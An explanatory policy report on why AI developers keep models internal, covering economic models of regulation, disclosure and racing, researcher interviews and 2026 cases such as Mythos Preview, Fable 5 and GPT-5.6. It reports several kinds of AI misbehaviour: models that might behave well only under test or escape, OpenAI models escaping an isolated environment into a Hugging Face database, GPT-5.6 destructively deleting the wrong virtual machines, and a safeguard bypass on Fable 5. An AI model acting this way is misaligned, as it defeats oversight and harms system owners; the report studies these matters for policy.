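With r = 2, an equal revenue share (δ = 0.5) and cost coefficients of 1, each side receives 1 for every unit of final safety. D and G each add safety until the next increment costs as much as it earns, which happens at a contribution of 0.5. Without a rule, final safety is therefore 1.0 and each side's profit is 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now suppose a regulator requires D, and only D, to deliver safety of at least 0.8, which is below the 1.0 the product already reaches. G can now contribute nothing to safety, because the law obliges D to reach 0.8 when it would otherwise add only 0.5. Reaching 0.8 costs D 0.64 and brings in 0.8, so D still earns 0.16 and stays in business. G earns 0.8 at no cost, up from 0.75. Final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.8, an effect Laufer and colleagues call backfiring.

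In this example, a floor on D between 0.75 and 1.0 backfires. A lower floor changes nothing, because G would earn less by relying on it than by contributing. The paper proves that, in this one-attribute version, some weak floor on the specialist alone will backfire for any split of revenue between the two sides.

Rules that include G do better. The results below use the same formulas, with floors chosen for illustration.

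| Rule | G contributes | Final safety | G earns | D earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Floor of 0.8 on D | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Floor of 0.6 on G | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Floors of 0.6 on G and 1.2 on D | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With a floor on G alone, safety rises a little, and G pays for an improvement that mostly benefits D. Laufer and colleagues likewise found modest gains from regulating the general-purpose developer alone, though this could fall short of the highest safety levels. Suitable floors on both G and D leave both better off than no rule. Without a rule, each wants the other to contribute more but can't trust a promise to do so, and the law makes that promise binding. Laufer and colleagues found the same broad pattern in 49,686 simulated games in which the two sides also invested in performance. Weak rules backfired when they fell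 mainly on the specialist, and the burden was divided about equally under the rules that helped both sides.

These results support regulating general-purpose developers, not only the companies that use their models. They have little bearing on hoarding, because neither G nor D can finish a model and keep it. Either can abstain, but then both earn nothing.

A rule that applies only to the frontier developer can lead it to withhold a model that it would release if the rule also covered its customers. Suppose G could earn 0.745 by using its model in-house. With no rule, G would release, because release pays 0.75. A floor on G alone lowers the return from release to 0.74, so G would withhold. Floors on both G and its customer raise that return to 0.84, so G would release. The differences are small because the numbers in the example are small, and in practice G would probably use its better alternative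 to bargain for a larger share of revenue.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does let the developer decline to release. It examines laws that exempt sufficiently open models from certain duties. The developer chooses how open to make its model, from zero (no release) to one (everything public), and pays a penalty if it falls short of the legal standard. Developers of high-performing models have more to lose by opening them, because they can charge for access, so they are more inclined to stay closed and pay the penalty. If the penalty and the standard are both very high, the developer leaves the market.

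Qiu and colleagues call withdrawal the worst outcome, since nobody then gains anything from the model. This follows only because they assume that a developer has no use for an unreleased model. A real frontier developer could use one in its own research, so it might withdraw at a lower penalty than their formulas suggest.

### When companies keep costly information private

Whether or not it releases an AI model, a developer also has to decide how much to say about it. Economic theory offers a strong argument that companies will reveal everything. If a company stays silent, investors assume it has something to hide and value it accordingly, so companies with better-than-average news disclose it. The average among the silent companies then falls, which gives the best of them a reason to disclose too. This repeats until only the company with the worst news has nothing to gain by disclosing.

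Real companies keep secrets. In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia explained this by adding a cost of disclosure, such as giving useful information to a competitor. Zhu (2015) goes through his argument in *Discretionary Disclosure*. In the model, a manager privately learns something about the value of an asset and can announce it or not. Announcing it reduces the asset's value by a fixed amount, so the manager announces only news above a certain threshold. Investors cannot tell whether silence means bad news or good news that was not worth the cost of announcing.

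As a simplified example, suppose investors think a model is equally likely to be worth any amount from zero to $100 million, and that announcing its value costs $10 million. Investors will value a silent developer's model at $10 million, the average of zero and $20 million, because developers with models worth less than $20 million will keep quiet. Announcing would leave those developers with less than $10 million. If the cost doubles to $20 million, the threshold for announcing doubles to $40 million. If the cost is zero, everyone announces.

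Requiring disclosure on release can therefore discourage release even when the report is cheap to write. If the report would reveal something worth $10 million to competitors, that amount belongs in F along with the lawyers' fees. Disclosure costs may also fall over time, as rivals catch up and the information becomes less useful to them. A developer might then say much more about last year's AI model than about a new one.

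Companies also disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding it does them more harm, according to a later result of Verrecchia's that Richardson (2001) notes in *Discretionary Disclosure*. Reliable standard tests could therefore make silence about an AI model more harmful to its developer, even if no law required publication.

But this theory predicts that developers will stay silent about mediocre AI models, whereas the worry about hoarding concerns the best ones. The prediction assumes that an announcement costs the same whatever the news. If an exceptional result would alert rivals to a new method or prompt a government to intervene, the cost could rise with the value of the model. In the example, a developer with a model worth $90 million would stay silent if the announcement cost $85 million, because announcing would leave it with only $5 million and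 silence is worth $10 million. Disclosure theory can therefore explain why developers would conceal frontier capabilities, but only if the best results are also unusually expensive to announce.

### Whether rivals should know about each other's progress

Disclosure affects how rivals behave as well as what investors think. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe a race in which more information can make a disaster more likely. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

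How much safety the teams give up depends on their enmity, e, which ranges from zero, where a team does not mind who wins, to one, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of one. A bigger lead lets it be more careful and still win. If its lead is 0.3 and e is one, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

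For two teams with full enmity and a maximum capability of 1.5, the formulas give a 25% risk of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 50% if each team knows only its own capability and about 52% if all capabilities are public. In this case, most of the increase comes from teams learning their own capability. Developers that test their own AI models already know this, so hiding results from rivals would reduce the risk only slightly.

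Secrecy can also increase the risk. If enmity and maximum capability are both 0.5, the risk is about 78% when each team knows only its own capability and about 67% when everything is public. Under secrecy, a weak team takes risks because it fears a stronger rival. With public knowledge, it may find that it is well ahead and can take more care. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favor secrecy only in some cases, and they mention sharing technology as a way to reduce enmity.

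Some experimental evidence suggests that position in a race affects caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict these choices once the researchers accounted for race position and earlier moves. These results come from exploratory analyses of a stylised game, so they are weak evidence about companies, but they suggest that news of a rival's breakthrough could make a company that is behind more reckless.

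The race in Armstrong and colleagues' model happens all at once, so no team can slow down in the hope that others will follow. Secrecy looks worse when teams can do this. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point. If the news travels very slowly, neither may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain. Faster news does not always help, because when the firms only partly trust each other to be rational, somewhat faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

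A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models the internal-public gap directly. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, with full speed set to 1, while safety research advances at a steady rate, g. The firms avoid the risk if they advance together at g, but each sees its rival's progress only after a lag, L, when the rival deploys its model. A firm that secretly switches to full speed therefore gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the other can respond. If safety research advances at half of full speed and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed progress.

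The lag's effect depends on how dangerous the technology is. At low risk, the firms race whatever the lag. At sufficiently high risk, they can sustain restraint at any lag. In between, restraint holds only if the lag does not exceed a certain limit. A release-triggered rule that delays deployment by a month would lengthen the lag and could push it past that limit. The rule would then undermine restraint between developers even though neither wanted to hoard.

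Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by having an outside evaluator work inside the company. Confidential reports to a government would not have this effect unless officials passed the information on. They make the important simplification that an AI model produces neither profit nor danger until it is deployed, so they leave out the faster research that makes internal use attractive, as well as accidents inside the company.

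### Testing a proposal for internal model transparency

Under a 2026 proposal called internal model transparency, a developer that began using an AI model internally would also have to offer it to researchers at rival companies, though not necessarily to the public. The aim is to remove a competitive reason for automating AI research. If one company built an excellent coding model, its rivals could use that model in their own work, so the company would gain less by racing to build it.

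The proposal makes secrecy less valuable to a developer deciding whether to release a model. The developer in the earlier example had monthly sales of $400 million, imitation losses of $100 million and computing power worth $291 million to its staff. If the imitators are the same rivals that now have access by law, it loses the $100 million a month whether or not it sells the model to the public, so its monthly gain from public release rises from $9 million to $109 million. Even with the one-month delay and the $50 million compliance cost, release would be worth $495 million more than withholding.

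The developer also has less reason to build the model. For coding models that speed up AI research, this is the intended effect. Under the proposal, companies would rely on each other's coding models and spend their money elsewhere. A possible side effect is less work on safety, since Laufer and colleagues' analysis suggests that a company may contribute less when it knows the next one has to make up the difference. A developer that handed an internal model to well-resourced rivals might leave some of the testing to them, although those rivals could find problems that its own staff had missed.

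Forced sharing would also narrow the leader's advantage. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a lead of 0.6 and full enmity give a safety level of 0.6. If sharing cut the lead to 0.3, the safety level would fall to 0.3 unless enmity also fell by half. Sharing might reduce enmity, but companies forced to give competitors access to their best models may not become friendlier.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* provides the strongest support, because the proposal would almost eliminate the lag before rivals learn of each other's progress. But this benefit comes from information, and an evaluator inside the company could provide much of that information without the company handing over its technology. The proposal also acknowledges that sharing would probably speed up AI progress in the short term by helping weaker companies catch up, and that a slowdown is harder to arrange among more companies.

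The proposal would also be difficult to enforce. A company could offer rivals a weakened version of its best model, charge a prohibitive price or call the model an experiment. Disclosure theory suggests that companies would be most tempted to do this with the models most worth sharing. The proposal could lead the leading companies to withhold less from each other while encouraging them to conceal what they were using.

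### What the calculations cannot settle

None of these analyses can show how many developers are close enough to the break-even point for a rule to change their decision. That number depends mainly on the value of internal use, which outsiders can't observe and developers themselves may not know precisely. In the $400 million example, an error of a few percent in s would have changed the developer's decision.

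These models also treat each company as a single decision-maker with a fixed aim, usually profit. A company whose leaders fear a public scandal, or whose staff threaten to resign, might behave differently at the same prices. Qiu and colleagues note that a legal threshold can influence firms even when the penalty is small, because firms treat the threshold as a target or expect competitors to meet it. The models with one or two developers are also of little use for predicting concentration, since they fix the number of companies in advance.

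If duties triggered by release cause withholding, the release calculation predicts that a developer will sometimes sell an AI model in countries where those duties are light and hold it back where they are heavy. Researchers could check whether this happens. Computing power and fear of imitation are much less likely to explain such a difference, because a rival that can buy access in one country can usually copy the model from there.

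## What researchers and policy experts expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and asked whether companies would release a model that could greatly speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such a model internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers. Three of those six thought it would vary by company, since Meta, for example, has a more open culture than OpenAI. One researcher interviewed predicted that companies would keep large base models private and sell cheaper distilled versions.

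### What the interviews found

Field and colleagues spoke to each researcher for 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025 and kept their names private. Seven worked at frontier companies and four used to. Nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at non-profits. By "internal" they generally meant not released publicly or commercially, so a model shared with a government agency could still count as internal.

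| Expected outcome | Reason given | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Stays internal | Selling the model would help competitors | 12 |
| Stays internal | Computing power is scarce | 10 |
| Stays internal | Others might copy or misuse the model | 6 |
| Public release | Companies need revenue and investors | 10 |
| Public release | Governments would intervene | 7 |
| Public release | A company's business model or culture favours openness | 6 |
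| Public release | Outside customers have valuable specialised uses | 4 |
| Public release | Secrets would leak anyway | 3 |

One former frontier-company researcher roughly quantified the second reason, suggesting that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. On that estimate, selling the computing power would be the better use of it only if a customer paid more than $1 million. A startup founder thought this reasoning left out investors, saying that companies have to raise perhaps another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to do it.

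The cost or delay of complying with safety rules is not among the common reasons for withholding. Government comes up only as something that would stop companies from keeping these models to themselves. One researcher expected an FBI raid, while others described a gradual build-up of evaluations, transparency requirements and compulsory access for officials. Only some of these interventions would make a model available to the public, since a company could give a government agency full access without selling the model to anyone.

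The researchers did not name regulation as a reason to withhold models, but this is weak evidence that it would not be one. The interviewers asked what companies would do, and none of their prepared questions was about how a safety law might change that decision. SB 53 became law only as the interviews were ending, so the researchers had almost no experience of such rules. Their answers do suggest that a company could have enough reason to withhold a research-capable model without any regulation.

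The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% accepted. They recruited seven participants from the literature on AI that improves itself or automates research, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who find the subject important were probably more likely to accept. Twenty people gave clear answers, so one person changing sides would move the result by five percentage points.

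The classification also has weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude model sorted each participant's position into a category from the transcripts. Field alone developed the themes, and nobody measured whether a second reader would have agreed. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expect companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for internal use, but adding all six mixed answers to the ten gives only 16. The abstract may describe a looser expectation, but the figure of ten is safer to use because it is based on a defined question.

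### Commercial advantage with or without regulation

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, written mainly by staff of the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a fuller version of the competitive argument. AI researchers are among the scarcest and most expensive staff an AI company employs. If a model could do their work, a company might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, which could be worth far more to it than the income from selling access. Faster research would also help it build its next model sooner, so a company already in the lead could keep extending that lead. Selling the model would give rivals the same advantage.

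The argument also implies that a company has a reason to conceal a breakthrough until its lead is secure, because announcing it may provoke rivals into working harder. Whether this applies today depends on how much a model speeds up research and whether a leader can turn that speedup into an advantage its rivals cannot copy.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) makes a similar case, citing an internal coding assistant that Google's engineers use and that was trained on the company's own data. This shows that companies do keep useful tools to themselves, but it is not a clear example of denying rivals a general capability, because Google would have reason not to sell a model trained on its private code even if it had no competitors.

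OpenAI kept systems internal for long periods before any frontier-specific law applied to them. It had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023, and a voice-copying system for more than a year. But OpenAI said it spent the time before GPT-4's release on safety research, risk assessment and further development, so that delay does not show a commercial motive.

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that after GPT-4, companies seemed to spend less time using models internally before releasing them. They cite three weeks of outside testing before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may have used GPT-5 internally for longer than the outside testers did. Still, for a time, the pressure to sell models seems to have outweighed the pressure to withhold them. Delaney and colleagues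 expect companies to become more reluctant to release models as the models contribute more to AI research. By April 2026, Anthropic was limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, saying that wide access would help attackers.

This is all consistent with the claim that rules can encourage withholding. Kwon and Casper expect companies to organise their work to keep the benefits of automation, whatever rules apply. On this view, companies withhold models mainly because the models are commercially valuable, and duties triggered by release give them a further reason.

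Regulation and competition would lead companies to withhold different models. Suppose a company trains two models with the same amount of computing power, one excellent at AI research and the other at translation. A law based on training compute treats them alike, so if the duties it imposes on release are the main reason companies withhold models, the company should be reluctant to sell either. If competition is the main reason, it should sell the translation model and keep the research model.

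### The argument against delaying release

Experts also disagree about whether delaying release is desirable. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, published *Beware delaying public deployment* in mid-2026. It tentatively recommends that nobody delay a model's public release without also slowing AI development and internal use.

The argument concerns two kinds of disaster. An AI system might seize power in pursuit of goals that no human has, or it might do so on behalf of one person or a small group. In simplified form, the steps are:

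1. A company uses a model internally to do AI research, and the model helps to build a more capable successor.
2. The company releases the successor. If the successor is both able and inclined to seize power, it does so then. Otherwise the company uses it for research and the cycle repeats.
3. The successor's goals depend on the model that did the research. If that model already had bad goals, the time to intervene was before the company put it to work.
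4. A safety test just before release therefore comes too late. A very capable system might behave well only while under test, influence the decision to release it, or escape. Competitors might also press the company to release it, or thieves might steal and publish its weights.
5. Meanwhile, the delay leaves the public and officials with an outdated idea of what AI can do, concentrates power in the company, and denies outside safety researchers the best tools.

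Steps 3 and 4 depend on a model being able to do most AI research with little supervision. If people still check the important work, they are more likely to notice a problem before release, and pre-release testing is more useful. Step 5 doesn't depend on this assumption, because a legislature that learns about a model nine months late will react late whether or not the model has bad goals.

One reader replied that the risk of a takeover seemed much greater from an internally deployed model than from a released one. This objection weakens the description in step 2 but supports the advice to focus on internal use. For models close to automating AI research, a footnote in the post goes further and suggests that companies release them publicly before using them for that work. Companies would have a strong reason to resist this, because it would reverse the usual order and remove the head start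 that makes withholding attractive.

The post lists measures that have delayed or could delay model releases: Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, the US government's restrictions on Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and proposals to make developers liable for serious harm. Only the three laws are frontier-specific rules. Anthropic's decision was voluntary, and the government aimed its restrictions at named models.

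SB 53 and the RAISE Act are weak examples of the problem, because the transparency report they require at release need not take long to prepare. The AI Act could cause longer delays, especially if courts decide that it does not cover internal use. The post does not estimate the delay from any of these laws.

Its objection to liability assumes that internal use does no direct harm, so only released models would expose a developer to lawsuits. This assumption soon became harder to maintain. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under internal testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. A company in Hugging Face's position could suffer losses from a model that nobody outside OpenAI can use. Liability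 might therefore also discourage careless internal use, but it would do little about harm that no outsider notices.

### Misuse and the value of a head start

The most obvious objection to the post is that public release gives criminals and terrorists dangerous abilities. According to the post, delaying release probably does reduce misuse in the short term, but the effect over roughly one to five years is unclear, because gradual release also teaches society about the risks and lets more defenders prepare. Beyond five years, delay is probably harmful in the post's view, though not conclusively.

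The balance may also differ between threats. Defending against a biological weapon is probably harder than defending against a cyberattack, but developers can train a model to refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders much. In cybersecurity, the same request can come from someone repairing a system or someone attacking it, so refusing it can also hinder defenders.

The post says the biggest downside of release is plausibly its effect on AI research. Other companies could use a released model in their own research or distil it, which would speed up the whole field and shrink the leader's advantage. Developers might block customers from using a model for frontier AI research, which the post says Anthropic has begun trying to do. The post's guess, made with little confidence, is that the benefits of release are still larger. Delaying release might also be a political step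 towards delaying internal use, which the post says would be good.

AI Frontiers sees more value in the period before release, an "adaptation buffer" in which security firms could use an advanced model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Calculations by Landolt and colleagues support such a head start, but not withholding a model from everyone. The AI Futures post argues, however, that giving access only to chosen partners misses most of the benefits of public release, because few people learn what the model can do.

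These positions are partly about different benefits. A few hundred security engineers may be enough to repair widely used software, but voters and most officials will not learn from that work how quickly AI is improving. A developer could partly serve both purposes by giving defenders early access and publishing its test results immediately. But published results are a poor substitute for using the model, and people may discount a company's account of its own product.

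### Disclosure as a remedy for secrecy

Another option is to let companies decide when to sell a model but require them to tell others about it. Five of the researchers in Field and colleagues' study clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits on self-improving AI, often unprompted. One said that the more precisely a regulator defines such a limit, the less closely it tracks the danger. According to the paper's abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency measures, but the count of five is more specific evidence.

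*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues for disclosure in general. It cites a 2024 index in which 14 leading developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. The report argues that if companies had to publish their safety practices and let others verify them, careless companies would stand out and careful ones would gain a better reputation, so competition would reward safety as well as speed.

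The report also answers the objection that disclosure gives away trade secrets. Companies can publish what their competitors already know with little harm to their competitive position, and can send more sensitive information to the government if the government keeps it secure. Companies already have much of this information, so reporting it should be fairly cheap.

Verification is the weak point where hoarding is concerned. The report supports outside evaluation partly because thousands of people are willing to test AI models, far more than any company employs, but most of them could not test a model that a developer withheld. The report also favours legal protection for employees who report wrongdoing, and acknowledges that transparency alone does not guarantee accountability.

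In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a brief for the Brennan Center, a New York law and policy institute, Toh (2026) goes further and argues that safeguards must cover risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases. Such rules would remove part of the legal advantage of withholding capabilities.

The state laws mostly leave open what a company should report. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report how their internal models differ from public ones, how long those models work without human direction, and what share of the computing they use to run models goes to internal ones. Developers would also publish results on a few standard tests after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Outsiders could then track the gap between internal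 and public models without access to the models or their code.

There is some evidence that outside scrutiny finds problems a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic cooperated with him, however, and a company forced to admit an evaluator may be much less helpful.

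Delaney and colleagues propose that a company write a report whenever it begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In the report, the company would argue that this use is safe, based on what the model can do, whether it shows signs of harmful aims, and what it has access to. A separate confidential part would cover defences against employees who might steal or misuse the model, since publishing them could help those employees get round them.

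Current laws require much less. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an AI policy group, told Transformer that the laws set no minimum standard for the safety practices companies describe. In California, a single science adviser reviews companies' summaries of the risks from using their models internally. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these summaries public, but legislators dropped the requirement after strong opposition from companies.

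That opposition suggests companies value their secrecy. But publishing the summaries would make withholding a model less useful, because the summaries are due whether or not a company releases anything, and rivals and the public would learn more about unreleased models. The greater danger is that companies would respond by assessing less or writing vaguer summaries. Woodside says outsiders cannot tell what the present summaries contain.

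Disclosure also carries a risk that the California report's hopeful account of competition leaves out. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal research, its competitors might feel compelled to do the same. They suggest giving regulators the details and the public a summary, or publishing some facts after a short delay. A confidential report avoids alarming competitors but does little for broad public awareness, which the AI Futures post gives as a reason for early release. A delayed report does more for public awareness, provided the delay is short compared with the time needed to build the next model.

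## Which models were withheld in 2026, and why

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public. In June the US government made the company shut off two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. None of these decisions came from a frontier-specific statute such as California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act. Both companies also withheld research models during the year, but there is much less evidence about why.

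### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. The company worried that the model might damage its internal systems, so for the first time it ran a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). On 7 April, it gave access to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

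Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. That ability would help attackers as well as defenders. No law required Anthropic to withhold the model, and Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that the California and New York laws give regulators no power to stop a release.

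Anthropic's own rules did not require the decision either. The company wrote in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks. It had also concluded that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even after a general release. The decision was therefore a one-off judgement about cyberattacks, and another company could have released the model after seeing the same test results.

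Anthropic probably wasn't withholding the model to avoid the paperwork that comes with release. It published a system card of more than 240 pages, its first for a model it was not selling generally, so keeping the model from the public would have saved it very little work.

A competitive motive is harder to rule out. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy internal use of the model for coding, data generation and model training, so the company's researchers had a tool that most of their competitors lacked. But Google, which competes with Anthropic at the frontier, was a Glasswing partner by the end of June, and a company guarding its lead would probably not give a rival even restricted access. Anthropic also worked on safeguards for a public version and doubled the number of researchers and engineers assigned to them in the month before launch, as one would expect if the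 safety reason was genuine.

Developers restricted access in this way long before frontier-specific laws existed. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, citing the risk of disinformation, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, described Mythos as the first model since GPT-2 that its developer initially kept from all public use. RUSI also notes that some people saw the restrictions on Mythos as a publicity stunt.

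### The export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. On 12 June the company received a Commerce Department order that barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

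The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. According to an official cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and sent the order when that failed.

Anthropic argued that the finding was minor because every other model it tested, including several weaker ones, could write the same exploit (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

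On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Secondary accounts disagree on some of these dates. The two letters were two weeks apart, for example, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) puts them one week apart.

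Under the settlement, Mythos 5 returned only to approved American organisations, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Anthropic had wanted to include its international partners and was still negotiating their access when Fable 5 came back.

This order, unlike the other restrictions of 2026, also affected internal use. Anthropic's foreign employees lost the right to use both models on 12 June, and the 26 June letter restored their access only to Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). American employees could have kept using both models without breaking the order, but Anthropic did not say in its June statements whether they did.

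The Commerce Department based the order on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its general export regulations, which apply to many kinds of goods, software and technology. The order therefore did not come from a frontier-specific statute, although the government applied it only to one company's most capable models. The law firm Mayer Brown considers this use of the export rules unprecedented. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

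The government's action could either discourage or encourage future hoarding. If a foreign employee's use of a model counts as an export, a developer cannot avoid the controls by keeping the model in-house. But the government acted because Amazon had found a weakness in a product on public sale, and Amazon could not have tested a model that only Anthropic's staff could use. A developer may therefore see the risk of a sudden shutdown, which is very hard to estimate in advance, as another reason against releasing a model.

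The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with government testers if what they disclose can lead to enforcement. Anthropic initially did the opposite and promised officials more early access to its models, but it was trying to get its products back on the market at the time.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before releasing it to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting access at the government's request, and that this should not become the long-term default. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, then ran more tests. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July.

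Accounts differ on how much choice OpenAI had. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the day before the general release, reported that the administration had given the company the go-ahead. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed to Executive Order 14409, which bars mandatory licensing. Axios also reported that the government had approved the companies participating in the preview, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government which companies were participating. The request was formally voluntary, but it came two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's models, so refusing would have been a serious risk for OpenAI.

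OpenAI had its own safety reasons for a phased release. One it gave was that test results cannot capture every way people might use a model. It had also expected that it might need to stagger the launch, though not with such tight limits. OpenAI would probably have taken some of the 13 days even without the request.

The limit on GPT-5.6 applied only to outside customers. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that internal deployment had significantly accelerated its development process. It also described problems that the limit could not prevent. In one internal incident, a user told the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others.

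### Research models and mathematics

OpenAI and Anthropic also announced mathematical results from models that nobody outside the companies could use. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published on 20 February, contains an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture open since 1946. Tech Jack Solutions lists that model as internal only.

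On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Unreleased Astra Model Advanced 10 Long-Standing Math Problems* (2026). On 10 August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised the proven minimum share of zeros of the Riemann zeta function that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. In September, an internal OpenAI model resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down.

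The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, in November, is a less certain example. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude but did not say which version he had used, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that he had asked "Dario", apparently Anthropic's chief executive, about announcing the proof, and that "there was a constraint to respect", which he did not explain. The remark suggests that the company had some say over when the result came out, but it does not show that Anthropic was withholding the model.

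The companies did not hide that they had strong internal models, since they announced these results. The results are weak evidence of why the companies withheld the models. A research model may be unfinished, or too slow and expensive to sell, and a company that uses such a model for mathematics is not holding back a finished product.

A case from July 2025 suggests that computing costs can affect whether a company releases a model. After an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the company said it would not release anything that capable "for a while". Ars Technica's *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* suggested that the experiment had probably needed far more computing power than a consumer product could use. This was the outlet's inference, not OpenAI's explanation. The announcement came before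 SB 53 became law and before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so neither yet imposed requirements on a release.

### The restricted cryptography findings

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said that they had found weaknesses in cryptography with their models' help, told the government about them and limited access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research, but they did not announce a pause.

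Security is the obvious explanation, because people cannot quickly replace a widely used encryption method. It is less clear how much the companies were following their own judgement and how much they were responding to the government. Less than a week earlier, Anthropic had published four papers on another branch of cryptography, all with results from an internal Claude model, so it was not withholding everything in the field.

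### How long the public waited

These episodes give rough figures for the internal-public gap, measured as the time from a model's first known use by a developer or the government to its general release.

| Model | In use by | General release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 24 February | 9 June, when Fable 5 offered similar general abilities | 15 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 | Late May | 9 July | At least 6 weeks |
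| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August | About 8 September | At least 5 weeks |
| Anthropic's internal model of August | August | Not released by 5 December | At least 3 months |

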